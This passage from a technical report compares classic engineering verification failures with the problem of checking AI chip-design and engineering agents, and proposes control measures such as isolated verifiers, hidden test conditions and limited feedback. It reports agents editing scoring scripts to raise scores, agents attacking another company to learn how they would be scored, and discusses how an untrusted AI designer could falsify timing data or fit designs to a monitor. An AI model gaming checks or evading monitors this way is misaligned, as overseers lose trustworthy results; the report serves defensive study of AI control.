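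The roof measured 91 by 110 metres and consisted of two horizontal grids of steel bars, one above the other, with diagonal bars between them. The weight of the roof compressed the bars in the upper grid, and a long bar under compression can buckle sideways. Bracing a bar at its midpoint helps a great deal, because the load at which a slender bar buckles is proportional to

1/L²,

where L is the distance between braces. The specification called for a brace every 4.57 metres. Along the edges of the finished roof, the braces were 9.14 metres apart, which by this formula cuts the buckling load to a quarter. In the interior, the midpoint braces held the bars in only one direction.

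The computer analysis could not reveal this because the model included only the two grids and the main diagonals, not the intermediate braces, and applied the roof's weight only where the main bars met. On the real roof, short posts also pressed on some bars at their midpoints and bent them. The investigators concluded that a model with the missing braces and loads would have exposed the instability. They calculated overloads of 852% in the outermost top bars on the east and west sides, 213% in those on the north and south sides, and 72% in interior bars that ran east to west. A more accurate solver would not have helped, because the model would still have lacked those braces and loads.

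A rule checker could have found some of the other faults. Some bars were too slender for the US steel code, and bolt holes had removed too much metal from others. The investigators thought these violations contributed to the collapse but probably did not cause it alone.

The structure showed signs of trouble during construction. While the frame was still on the ground, inspectors told the engineers that some of the joints had moved too far. Once jacks had lifted it into place, it sagged twice as much as the computer model had predicted. The engineers answered that differences between theory and reality were to be expected. The frame weighed 23 pounds per square foot instead of the 18 they had assumed, but if it had behaved like the model, 28% more weight would have produced only about 28% more sag.

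A subcontractor then found that the outside panels would not fit the distorted frame, and the project manager told the subcontractor to deal with the problem or take responsibility for the delay. Workers cut and rebuilt the supports until the panels fitted. A year after the roof was finished, a resident complained about the visible sag, and the engineers and the contractor assured the city that the roof was safe.

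The engineers had used a state-of-the-art program because the design was unusual, and their confidence in the program led them to dismiss the measurement that contradicted it. A protocol can guard against this by setting how far a measurement may differ from the prediction before anyone takes it. A larger difference should stop the work until someone other than the designer has explained it. Hartford had no such person, because the construction manager had refused to hire a structural engineer to inspect the work and the city had not required its usual peer review.

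Investigators still disagree about how the collapse began. A second firm, Loomis and Loomis, agreed that there were gross design errors but thought the bars had twisted before they bent sideways. A consultant for the architect's insurer blamed a weld that held the scoreboard, and the design firm disputed the Zetlin report.

### Intel's Cougar Point chipset

Cougar Point was a support chip that connected a computer's processor to its disks and other devices. On 31 January 2011, about three weeks after computers with the chip went on sale, Intel announced that some of the chip's disk ports could degrade over time. Intel stopped shipments and began making a corrected version.

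*The Source of Intel's Cougar Point SATA Bug* (Shimpi, 2011) reports that, according to Intel vice president Steve Smith, the fault was in one transistor in the clock circuit for the four slower disk ports. The transistor had very thin gate insulation so that a low voltage could switch it on. Intel had applied too high a voltage, so more current leaked than the designers expected. The leakage could increase with use until the ports stopped working. The two faster ports had their own clock circuit and were not affected.

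The chip did not need this transistor, which was left over from an earlier design. Intel fixed the fault by changing a metal layer to disconnect the transistor's voltage. Shimpi also reports that the fault first appeared in a revision of the chip. Only the revised version went to customers.

The chips worked normally when new, so they passed Intel's tests and those of the computer manufacturers. The Register's *Intel shakes off $1bn chipset flaw* (2011) reports that one manufacturer then tested the chips harder and saw many data errors on the slower ports. High temperature and voltage speed up the damage, so such a test can reveal in days a fault that would otherwise take years to appear.

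Intel estimated that about 5% of chips in normal laptops would fail within three years, and up to three times as many with heavy use or in hot conditions. Even if the failures were spread evenly over that period, a one-week test of 1,000 chips under normal conditions would produce an average of 0.33 failures, with a 72% chance of none. Because the leakage grows with time, the average for the first week would be even lower.

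Intel had shipped almost eight million of the chips, though few had reached consumers. It estimated that repairs and replacements would cost $700 million, and expected to lose about $300 million in revenue that quarter but little over the full year. The often-quoted figure of $1 billion is the sum of these two estimates.

An electrical-rule check for overvoltage could have caught the Cougar Point fault before manufacture, because it covers even transistors that the circuit does not need. A simulation of ageing could also have caught it if it included the clock circuit. Intel did not say in its announcement whether it lacked such a check, had switched it off or had given it the wrong voltage. Describing Cougar Point as a case of a missing rule is therefore an inference from the kind of fault.

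### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the standard laboratory emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during that test. In the test, a car runs on rollers through a published schedule of speeds while instruments analyse its exhaust. The instruments gave correct readings, so the cars would still have passed under the same schedule with more careful measurements.

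The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research organisation, expected American diesel cars to be clean and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. It paid engineers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable exhaust analyzers on board. The engineers published the results in May 2014. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, depending on the route, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both cars met the limit when tested on rollers in a California state laboratory.

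The third car, a BMW, generally stayed at or below the limit on the road. This made the result much more convincing, because it showed that neither the portable instruments nor ordinary driving could explain the excess.

The road tests showed a discrepancy but not its cause. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. In December 2014, it recalled the cars for a software update. California's regulators tested updated cars the following year, in the laboratory and on the road, and found they still exceeded the limit. The regulators would not approve the company's 2016 diesel models without an explanation. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted it had installed software to defeat the test. About 11 million cars worldwide contained it.

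A monitor can make the same comparison by measuring a product in the standard test and in realistic use. It can then escalate any large unexplained gap between the two results. This matters most for products with software or digital logic, which can respond to their surroundings.

### Comparing the causes

| Product | Main cause | Why repeating the same check would not have helped | What could have exposed the flaw |
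|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipner A | Numerical error | The same mesh gives the same shear force | A hand calculation or a finer mesh |
| Hartford roof | Wrong model of the object | The program analyzes the same incomplete roof | A new model built from the construction drawings |
| Cougar Point | Missing rule (probably) | New chips work normally | A voltage limit for every transistor |
| Volkswagen diesels | Intent | The car recognises the test | Measurements on the road |

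A second vendor's program would have helped little at Hartford if it had read the first program's input file. Wackers reports that after the Sleipner accident, the research institute SINTEF recalculated the shear with other software and found much higher forces. Having someone rebuild the model from the drawings and specification is therefore a safer way to monitor a design than running the designer's model twice.

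The Volkswagen software was also easier to recognise as deliberate than a flaw in the other three products would have been. Once investigators understood the code, they could see that it was there to detect a test, and the company confessed. A skewed mesh, a missing brace or an excessive voltage on a leftover transistor would look like carelessness even if someone had introduced it on purpose.

### What case reports leave out

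Case reports cannot show how often checks miss a flaw. Sleipner A was the twelfth base of its type that Norwegian Contractors had built, but this doesn't mean the checks failed one time in twelve, because nobody has counted the flaws they caught in all twelve designs or the ones that remain in the other eleven without causing harm. The Hartford roof stood for five years. With less snow, it might have lasted much longer, and engineers might have cited it as a success for computer analysis.

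Flaws that are caught attract less attention than flaws that cause failures. While building an earlier platform, Statfjord A, Norwegian Contractors found cracks in the corners of the tricells and changed the shape and the steel in later designs. Mainly specialists know about those cracks, while many engineering courses cover the loss of Sleipner A.

Investigators also work backwards from a known failure, which can make the mistake seem more obvious than it was. Wackers argues that the Sleipner team made no error by the standards of the time, since its choices followed accepted practice and passed several reviews. That is fair to the team, but the check was still inadequate, because the team could have calculated the shear by hand at any point. Since those reviews missed the problem, a protocol also cannot count on experienced reviewers to recognise a harmful setting.

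The parties who pay for an investigation often have a stake in its result. Statoil and Norwegian Contractors needed to find a specific fault quickly so they could build a replacement in time to deliver gas under existing contracts. Lawyers chose to focus the damages claim on Norwegian Contractors, and SINTEF's technical reports remained confidential until the parties settled in 1997. The technical explanation of the Cougar Point fault comes almost entirely from Intel.

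Case reports are especially likely to miss deliberate flaws. Volkswagen's became public because researchers happened to measure the cars' emissions on the road and regulators pressed for an explanation. No report will describe a flaw as sabotage if it has never caused a failure or if investigators have mistaken it for ordinary wear.

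## How companies use these tools to check AI agents

The engineers who designed Sleipner A chose the mesh, ran the analysis and interpreted the results themselves. Siemens, Synopsys and Cadence, the three largest suppliers of chip-design software, now sell AI agents that can do similar work on chips for hours or days at a time. The companies present their older analysis engines as the safeguard, and Downing (2026) writes in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* that the new agents "all answer to older tools". The older tools protect the buyer only if the agent cannot change what they check or the data they rely on.

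### Three suppliers of chip-design agents

Siemens (2026) introduced its Fuse EDA AI Agent in March. It plans a job, gives parts of it to other agents, and runs tools from Siemens or other vendors. In July, Siemens (2026) announced a "self-verifying" version that checks its decisions against the company's engines as it works. According to All About Industries' *Siemens lets EDA agents check their own work*, the established tools still determine whether a result is correct, rather than the agent itself.

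In June, Cadence announced that its ChipStack agent could write and verify digital logic with full autonomy (*Cadence Unveils Industry’s First Fully Autonomous Virtual Engineer for Chip Design*, Design & Reuse). In September, Synopsys announced agents for design, manufacturing and simulation (*Synopsys Powers Autonomous Engineering with a Broad Portfolio of Long-Horizon Agents*, Design & Reuse).

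| Company | Engines it names | What the agent works on | Where a person comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | Calibre for layout rules, Questa One and Veloce for digital logic, Solido for custom circuits | Logic, layouts, testbenches and fixes for rule violations | The system supports human checkpoints, but Siemens does not say which steps have one |
| Cadence | Xcelium for logic simulation, Jasper for formal proofs | Logic and the plan for verifying it | Engineers can inspect and guide the work "as needed" |
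| Synopsys | Its "ground-truth engines" as a group | Analog layouts, manufacturing masks and test coverage, among others | The listed platform features include no approval step |

Siemens says its agent automates both the analysis and the "resolution" of design-rule violations. A violation can disappear because the agent moved a wire, or because someone waived it or edited the rule deck. Siemens does not say which of these the agent may do. A buyer would need to find out, because only moving the wire improves the chip.

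The two engines Cadence names for ChipStack are Xcelium, which simulates logic values, and Jasper, which proves logical properties. Neither calculates voltages or delays from device physics, although Cadence describes its engines as physics-based. The results from both tools depend on someone choosing the right tests and properties. ChipStack's tasks include interpreting the specification and planning the verification, so if it misreads the specification, the error could affect both the logic and its tests.

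All three companies offer access controls, mainly to keep confidential designs from leaking. A customer might be able to use them to stop the agent from editing rule decks and constraint files. Siemens also offers audit trails, which would help an engineer see what the agent had changed.

The published performance figures come from the companies and mostly concern speed. Cadence says its agent shortens a typical five-week verification loop to less than a day. Synopsys reports that verification finishes up to 50 times faster, with 20% higher coverage. Coverage measures how much of a design the tests exercise, so it can rise without the tests checking for the right behaviour. None of these figures measures how many flawed designs pass verification.

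### An agent that prepares the timing library

Siemens' main demonstration is characterization, the process of producing the cell library that static timing analysis uses to look up the delay of each type of gate. Hertz (2026), in *Siemens Upgrades Its AI Agent to Enable Self-Verifying Agentic AI EDA Workflows*, explains that every corner needs a separate SPICE run for each combination of input transition speed and output load. Suppose a library has 1,000 cells with four signal paths each, and every path needs 49 delays for rising outputs and 49 for falling ones. At 50 corners, that makes 19.6 million delays, far too many for an engineer to read.

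In the demonstration, the engineer asks the agent to characterize the library at every corner, says they are going to bed, and tells it to "Resolve any issues on your own." According to Siemens, the agent then runs the job, debugs it, validates the results and delivers the library without asking the engineer anything. Written instruction files guide its debugging.

In the Siemens toolset, Solido Characterizer runs the job, LibSPICE simulates the cells, Generator produces additional library files, and Analytics checks the results. Digital Engineering 24/7 reports that Generator trains AI models on the files from Characterizer and uses those models to produce more files without SPICE. Siemens also offers an AI feature that writes rules for validating library files. A company that uses both features relies on AI to produce some of its timing data and to write some of the tests of that data.

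Predicted delays are riskiest outside the range that SPICE has covered. A gate's delay is roughly proportional to

V/(V − V_t)^1.5,

where V is the supply voltage and V_t is the transistor's threshold. If V_t is 0.35 volts, the relative delay is 2.65 at 0.8 volts, 4.80 at 0.6 volts and 8.61 at 0.5 volts. A straight line through the values at 0.8 and 0.6 volts predicts only 5.88 at 0.5 volts, which is 32% too low. Siemens' models are more sophisticated than a straight line, but any model fitted to the higher voltages needs testing before someone relies on it at the lower one.

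Debugging can introduce errors too. Suppose a weak gate with a heavy load does not finish switching before the simulation ends. The agent could run the simulation for longer, which would give the correct delay. It could also delete that load from the table or enter an estimate for the missing delay. All three remove the error message, and an agent told to finish by morning has a reason to accept any of them.

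Hertz points out that timing tools can't detect a bad library entry, so they can approve a chip that will be too slow. An agent that prepares the library therefore controls part of the checker. Siemens describes one coordination layer that covers characterization, chip layout and signoff. If a company used it for all three, the same AI system could prepare both the circuit and the delays that determine whether the circuit passes. An untrusted designer could then understate a slow path's delay in the library instead of hiding the path. There is no report of a Siemens agent doing this. The agent's own SPICE checks probably catch many accidental errors, but they are weaker evidence if the agent also chose the simulation settings.

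Separating duties would restore most of the lost independence. Before the run, an engineer who is not responsible for the chip would set the transistor models, simulation tolerances, load ranges and acceptance rules. The agent could propose changes to these but not make them. An isolated verifier would then repeat some of the simulations with the approved settings, and the engineer would review any proposed changes before releasing the library. The agent that designs the chip would receive a read-only copy of the library.

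The repeated simulations have to include the most heavily used cells, because a random sample can miss too many errors. If 3,000 randomly chosen delays are all correct, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of the library's delays are wrong. In a library of 19.6 million delays, almost 20,000 could still be wrong.

Some of this review is already routine. Siemens' *Accelerate library characterization and verification with Solido Characterization Suite* (2026) describes training in which users review Generator's output and validate and compare libraries themselves. Siemens says the agent cuts a job that took weeks to a few days and makes it more than ten times faster, so a few hours of human review would take up little of the time saved. These are Siemens' own figures, and All About Industries notes that no independent benchmarks exist yet. Siemens also says such agents are already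 running in production, although it said in July that the new features would come in future releases.

### Load processing for a jet engine

*DUCTILE* (Pradas Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026) describes a study at GKN Aerospace, which makes jet-engine components. A language model interpreted instructions and prepared data, but tools the company had already verified did the engineering calculations. Engineers remained responsible for approving the results.

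The part was a turbine rear structure, which sits at the back of the engine. The engine's manufacturer had supplied new loads, while the shape, mesh and method of analysis stayed the same. The researchers made four realistic changes to the new data: the file had a different format, the units were imperial instead of metric, the attachment points had new names, and the manufacturer had asked for all forces in one direction to be multiplied by 1.04.

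The changes in units and in the force factor were the most dangerous, because a conventional script would have produced wrong numbers without an error message. If a program reads pounds of force as newtons, every load is about 4.4 times too small, and even an accurate finite-element solver would give the wrong stresses.

Two engineers used the agent to prepare the loads. One approved its plan and checked the finished work, and the other went through the task one step at a time. Both got the same correct files. The agent also ran ten times without an engineer on a longer task that included setting up and running the finite-element analysis, and it handled all four changes correctly every time. In another test, the agent had instructions to stop if the data did not match the company's documented method, and it stopped in all ten runs.

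Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. Using the same kind of calculation, Pradas Gómez and colleagues show that it would take 29 successes in a row to support a success rate of 90%, and 299 to support 99%. They recommend at least ten runs before deployment and more for critical tasks. The connection to the solver's server was a mock-up, so the test is stronger evidence about how the agent prepared the analysis than about the resulting stresses.

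Before the final test, the researchers also fixed problems in earlier versions of the system, which had fetched the wrong document, received contradictory instructions or made reasoning errors. Part of the fix was switching to a larger model. The final results came from Claude Opus 4.6. Another language model graded the runs and agreed with the human expert every time, but the agent passed every run, so a grader that approved everything would have agreed just as often.

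The agent is not fully separate from the verified tools, because it wrote the script that prepared the loads. A mistake in that script would enter the solver as legitimate input. The check therefore depends on the engineer's review, and the researchers found that such reviews can become careless. During development, they were more tempted to accept the agent's answer once a second AI agent had approved it, and they read the conclusion before examining the log. They suggest inserting deliberate errors to keep reviewers alert, as airports do with baggage screeners, but have not tested the idea.

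### A design loop with fixed loads

*Physics-in-the-Loop* (Berger, Usama and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents design parts. Some of the team work for the truck maker MAN Truck & Bus. One agent plans a part, another writes the code that draws it, and two more review its shape and strength. A finite-element program calculates the stresses, and the agents can read its results but cannot alter them.

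A separate file defines the forces, the supports and the space the part may occupy. It identifies the loaded and supported regions by coordinates, so the agents do not choose where the forces act. This avoids a weakness in Son and colleagues' experiments, where the agent labelled the loaded surfaces itself.

The benchmark has 20 basic load cases, each at five sizes and five levels of force, which makes 500 problems. The goal was a light part with a safety factor between 2 and 5. The safety factor is the stress at which the metal yields divided by the highest calculated stress. The agents had up to ten attempts at each problem.

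The team measured the value of the physics feedback by comparing parts from the full system with parts from a version in which the agents could judge only appearance. With the feedback, 49 of 83 parts (59%) were within the target range, compared with 6 of 27 (22%) without it. Most of the misses without feedback were stronger than necessary. Depending on the language model, 50% to 80% of the parts made without feedback were too strong, and up to 29% were too weak.

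Feedback did not help every model avoid weak parts. A quarter of Claude Sonnet 4.5's parts were too weak with or without it. Its designs also extended outside the permitted space 86% of the time, against 9% for Gemini 3 Flash. A control protocol therefore has to check a part's size and connections as well as its strength, and reject any part that fails one of these checks.

The same solver guided the agents and scored their parts, so the 59% measures how often the parts met that solver's criteria. Berger and colleagues report no tests of manufactured parts.

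### How often the first version of a chip works

Human-led chip projects show how much can go wrong after signoff. Siemens and Wilson Research Group regularly survey engineers about their projects, including whether they achieved first-silicon success, meaning that the first manufactured version of a chip is good enough for production. If it isn't, the company has to revise the design and manufacture it again, which engineers call a respin.

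Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports first-silicon success for only 5% of respondents working on custom-made chips, down from 14.4% in 2024. These figures exclude chips that customers can reprogram. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports a sample of 604 engineers, 320 of whom worked on custom-made chips. If all 320 answered the question, 5% represents about 16 people, and random sampling error alone would be about 2.4 percentage points either way.

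However, the sample was not random. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* explains that a commercial provider has recruited participants since 2024 and screened them for relevant experience. Earlier surveys used industry mailing lists. Flaherty, in *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success*, reports 32% for 2020 and 24% for 2022, but the change in recruitment makes it unclear how much of the later fall is real. The 2024 and 2026 surveys are easier to compare, although many 2024 participants skipped certain questions. The 2026 sample also has an especially large share of people working on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to design.

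Logic and functional errors remain a major cause of respins. Survey participants also reported problems with firmware, safety, security, power, clocking and timing. SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* lists the five top-ranked causes in the 2022 survey as logic, analog circuits, power consumption, clocking and manufacturing yield. Layout rules and static timing analysis do not cover most logic errors. Timing and clocking problems are closer to what the tools check, and may come from wrong constraints, inaccurate models or clock crossings that the analyzer did not check.

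Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes another kind of failure, in which every block passes its own tests but the blocks do not work together under real conditions. Different teams may have checked the hardware, software and power supply separately, without stating what they assumed about the other parts. Siemens does not claim that the fall in first-silicon success was caused by such interactions or any other single factor. It sells verification tools, so it has a commercial interest in drawing attention to the problem.

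The survey shows that errors often survive signoff even when nobody is trying to hide them. But a 95% respin rate does not mean that the checks miss 95% of flaws. Suppose the checks miss 1% of flaws, independently of each other, and any missed flaw forces a respin. The probability that a chip with n flaws works the first time is

0.99ⁿ.

A chip that starts with 193 flaws would then succeed 14.4% of the time, and one that starts with 298 would succeed 5% of the time. The checks would be equally good in both cases, so the difference would come only from the number of flaws.

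The survey would need to count the flaws that the checks caught, as well as those they missed, to calculate a false-acceptance rate. It would also need to separate missed errors from other reasons for a respin, such as low manufacturing yield. Even then, the rate would describe the mistakes that engineering teams make. An AI designer may make different ones, and an agent that revises a design hundreds of times against the same tool will tend to keep the flaws that the tool misses.

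## Measures that make a check harder to tune to

Anyone who relies on a checking tool can make the tool harder for an AI designer to exploit by controlling its files, limiting its output, restricting the designs it accepts or adding checks of a different kind. Each measure has drawbacks, and none catches everything the tool misses.

### Isolation and ownership

The simplest protection is an isolated verifier, like the one in *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench*, whose device models, rules, constraints and testbenches come from people or trusted code.

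*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured what happens without this separation. The agents had to improve small machine-learning programs, for example one that classified images, and a script in the same workspace calculated the score. Nobody told the agents to cheat, but in about half of the runs they edited the script or changed how it reported the score. These edits had no effect once a protected copy of the script outside the workspace calculated the score. The count includes every edit to the script, so some may have been clumsy coding rather than cheating. Both language models tested were small by current standards, so the rate is weak evidence about stronger agents.

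Atinafu and Cohen also ran scripted attacks that both altered the scoring script and read the hidden test answers. Protecting the script or hiding the answers alone stopped only one of these actions, and only the two protections together blocked every attack. A monitor therefore has to keep the designer from both reading its hidden loads and changing its files. Protecting the script added 25% to 31% to the typical run time when agents were editing files.

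Agents may go to great lengths to find out how their work will be checked. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that agents in an OpenAI evaluation attacked another company, and that their main aim seemed to be to learn how they would be scored.

Isolation does not help if the engineer's own testbench never tests start-up.

### Hidden conditions and limited feedback

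The monitor can keep a designer from fitting its design to the tested conditions by drawing those conditions at random from the whole range in the specification and keeping them secret. *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* publishes every electrical requirement but hides the testbenches that measure them.

Each result from the monitor still reveals something about the hidden conditions, so a designer that submits many versions can gradually fit its design to them. Probability theory gives a limit on how much of this fitting is possible.

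Suppose the monitor simulates each design under n independent random conditions. The design's true failure rate is the share of all permitted conditions, weighted by how likely the monitor is to draw them, under which it would fail in simulation. For a design chosen before the draw, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives the probability that the true failure rate exceeds the rate in the sample by ε or more. It is at most

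e^(−2nε²).

Now suppose the designer gets k pass/fail answers before it submits its final design. There are 2^k possible sequences of answers, and each sequence leads to one final design, so the designer can arrive at no more than 2^k designs, however cleverly it reasons. The probability that the sample is misleading by ε or more for any of them is at most

2^k × e^(−2nε²).

If δ is the risk of error that the monitor will tolerate, setting this expression equal to δ gives

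ε = √((k ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

With 2,000 conditions and δ = 0.05, the possible excess failure rate is 2.7 percentage points if the designer gets no answers and 7.1 points if it gets 25. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proves a general version of the counting step and shows that feedback adds up across rounds, so ten answers in one round and fifteen in the next count as 25.

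Numerical scores reveal much more than pass/fail answers. A three-digit figure carries about as much information as ten pass/fail answers. In the photonics experiments by Momeni and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra sent about 25 trial versions per task to the evaluator, which returned performance figures. If a monitor with 2,000 hidden conditions returned one three-digit figure for each of 25 versions, k would be 250 and the possible excess would be 21 points.

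The monitor can get a tighter limit by requiring the final design to pass under all n conditions. The same counting argument then limits the true failure rate to

(k ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n,

which is 0.15% with no answers and 1.0% with 25. The protocol can also stop at the first acceptance. Every earlier answer must then have been a rejection, so after up to 25 rejections there are only 26 possible final designs instead of about 34 million. Replacing k ln 2 with ln 26 gives a limit of 0.31%.

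Organisers of machine-learning competitions have the same problem, because entrants can submit many times against one hidden data set. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a leaderboard that shows a new score only if an entry beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the information this reveals grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) describes the method as fairly robust to many submissions but possibly vulnerable to entrants who use many accounts. A monitor should therefore keep a combined count of the answers it gives to all agents that might share them.

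Limiting feedback makes honest design harder. In *AnalogLayoutWorld*, agents could run the layout checks as often as they liked. Of the runs that eventually passed the design-rule check, 90.3% needed more than one attempt, as did 66.8% of those that eventually passed the comparison of layout and schematic. Both checks test the whole layout rather than a random sample, so there are no hidden conditions for the agent to learn. A protocol can therefore give the agent full reports from these checks and limit only the feedback from simulation, although the reports might help the agent find a gap in the rule deck.

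Large samples also take a long time to simulate. On one machine, 2,000 circuit simulations at three minutes each take 100 hours, and the same number of stent simulations at two hours each would take 167 days. Halving ε requires four times as many simulations.

The bound covers only failures that the simulator can show. If the simulator does not model the current limit of a via, a regulator with too few vias can pass under all 2,000 conditions. The draw can also miss rare conditions. A design that fails in one condition out of 10,000 has an 82% chance of passing all 2,000.

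### A second solver

A second solver helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the first one's. The best-known evidence that separately written programs share errors comes from an experiment Knight and Leveson published in 1986, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They tested a method in which several programmers write the same program separately and the system uses the majority answer.

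Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs from one specification. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. After a program passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a program they had tested heavily.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, and on two of those tests, eight programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 127 tests with multiple failures.

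Some of the shared errors came from the same misunderstanding. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different result when the computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle at the middle point is 180 degrees. Programs from different universities failed on the same inputs, so the pattern cannot be due to the programmers having had the same teacher.

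A second program was still useful. According to the published counts, a program failed an average of 702 tests in a million, while two programs picked at random failed together on about 13. Adding the second program therefore cut undetected failures by a factor of at least 54. With independent errors, the factor would have been about 1,900, so a company that assumed independence would have greatly overestimated its protection.

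Knight and Leveson caution that their result comes from one small problem and may not extend to other programs. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed it. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could establish independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions of a program easy to produce, which makes the question practical again. But if one model writes both solvers, both may contain the same misunderstandings of the problem.

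A more recent example uses one solver for design and another for checking. *CRAFT* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave an AI agent tables of transistor behaviour, computed in advance for many sizes and voltages, and a small program that uses the tables to solve a whole circuit. The agent designed each circuit without running SPICE, and HSPICE, a commercial version of SPICE, then simulated the finished circuit. With Claude Opus 5.5, all 20 runs across four circuits met every requirement in HSPICE, compared with only four of 20 with Claude Sonnet 5.

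This arrangement keeps the agent from tuning its circuit to HSPICE's numerical errors, because the agent sees none of HSPICE's results while it works. It also saved time. On the largest circuit, an amplifier with 37 transistors, the agent succeeded in all ten runs with the tables, typically in 28 minutes, compared with six of ten within an hour when it used HSPICE throughout.

The two solvers agreed closely. Leaving out two quantities that are normally near zero, 95% of the table-based figures for the final designs were within 5% of HSPICE's, and none of the larger differences changed a verdict. But both solvers probably rely on the same transistor models, since Park and colleagues describe the tables' error as a departure from the device model caused by interpolating between table entries. If so, the close agreement shows that the tables reproduce the model well, but not that the model matches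 real transistors. The HSPICE check also covered only typical transistors at 25 °C.

HSPICE did add some independent evidence, because it simulated an amplifier settling, whereas the agent's program used the amplifier's response to small signals to estimate how fast it settles. Only new measurements of real transistors could test the transistor models.

### Checks that need no reference answer

Some checks compare a result with a law of physics or a short hand calculation, as Ding and Do did with their ceiling on neutron intensity. Such checks run in seconds, and an engineer can usually derive them in a few hours.

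For a stationary part, the forces from the supports must balance the load. If the monitor calculates the load independently, this check catches a missing force or a mix-up between pounds and newtons. But forces can balance even when the stresses are wrong. In the two-element model of the hanging bar, the support force is exactly 10,000 newtons, although the highest calculated stress is 25% too low.

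A stricter check is whether the forces balance across an imaginary cut through the bar. Just below the support, the stress in the bar has to carry the entire load of 10,000 newtons. The model gives a stress of 75 megapascals over an area of 100 square millimetres, which carries only 7,500 newtons. The missing 2,500 newtons show that the mesh is too coarse. The hand calculation of shear that could have saved Sleipner A works the same way.

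Conservation of energy gives similar limits for circuits. In a linear voltage regulator, all the load current comes from the supply through the regulator. If the supply is at 3.3 volts and the output at 1.8, the efficiency cannot exceed 1.8/3.3, or 54.5%. A simulated efficiency of 60% would mean the measurement is wrong or the testbench supplies energy that the efficiency calculation leaves out.

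A hand-calculated bound could also have exposed the false checkerboards in topology optimization. If a flat sheet with holes is equally stiff in every direction, its stiffness as a fraction of the solid sheet's cannot exceed

d/(3 − 2d),

where d is the share of the area that contains material. For d = 0.5, the limit is 25%. The program calculated 50% for the checkerboard, so the monitor could reject that result without refining the mesh.

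Such bounds would not have caught the inflated signal quality of Yoshioka's converter, because many real converters achieve that figure.

### Restrictions on the design

Giving an AI designer fewer options leaves it fewer solver errors to exploit. In the earlier example of equally strong brackets, the top-scoring bracket of 1,000 looked 16% stronger than it was, and the top-scoring bracket of ten looked only 8% stronger. A company that accepts ten standard shapes instead of a thousand free-form ones gets the smaller error but may miss the best design.

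Restrictions also make past measurements more relevant, because the next bracket resembles the ones already tested. The protocol can require the same alloy and manufacturing method, a similar shape, and thicknesses and corner radii within the tested range. An untrusted designer could still pick the point in that range where the solver is least accurate, so the tested brackets should include the extremes.

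For circuits, the protocol can allow only components from an approved list and require each one to stay within its model's validity range. In *CRAFT*, nearly every transistor had to stay at least 50 millivolts inside saturation, the region where its current depends only weakly on the voltage across it. The program also reported whether each transistor's operating point was inside the tables. Such rules make a blind search much harder. Park and colleagues tried four conventional optimizers, most with 1,000 candidates per run, and none produced a circuit that met every requirement without a good starting design.

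Strict rules also reject working designs. In *AnalogLayoutWorld*, GPT-6 Astra's layouts passed every simulation in 82.5% of attempts but met all the acceptance criteria in only 70.8%. Limits on the layout's shape and style accounted for most of the gap. These limits were meant to keep layouts compact and well organised rather than to stop hidden flaws, but a security rule could reject good designs in the same way.

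A restriction can remove a blind spot if engineers already know what causes the flaw. For example, a rule requiring a minimum number of vias for a given current would have rejected the regulator with ten vias. But a list of approved parts can't rule out a harmful combination that nobody has thought of.

### Physical tests

Even with all the measures so far, the physics in the model could be wrong. Momeni and colleagues acknowledge that a design that passes their evaluator may be difficult to make or may behave differently in an experiment. Measuring a prototype is the most direct way to find out. The monitor should keep the measurement points secret from the designer. It should also test the prototype in realistic use, since road tests exposed the Volkswagen cars that had passed in the laboratory.

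Proof loading means applying more than the working load to a finished part. If a bracket must carry 6,000 newtons and survives 9,000, it was strong enough at that moment, whatever the solver predicted. The test also limits the size of any hidden crack. A cracked metal part breaks when

stress × √(crack length)

reaches a value that depends on the material and the shape. The proof load is 1.5 times the working load, so a crack has to be about 1.5² = 2.25 times as long to break the bracket in service as it would to break it in the test. The time a crack needs to grow by that factor gives a minimum life, provided the loads in service are as expected.

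Engineers can proof-load every part, but the test takes time and can lengthen cracks. It checks the part's strength only for the load direction and temperature used, and it doesn't reveal corrosion that hasn't started.

Burn-in looks for faults that appear later by running a product hot, often at a raised voltage. For electromigration, a common approximation is that lifetime is proportional to

J⁻² × e^(E/(k_B T)),

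where J is the current density, T the absolute temperature, k_B Boltzmann's constant and E an energy that depends on the metal.

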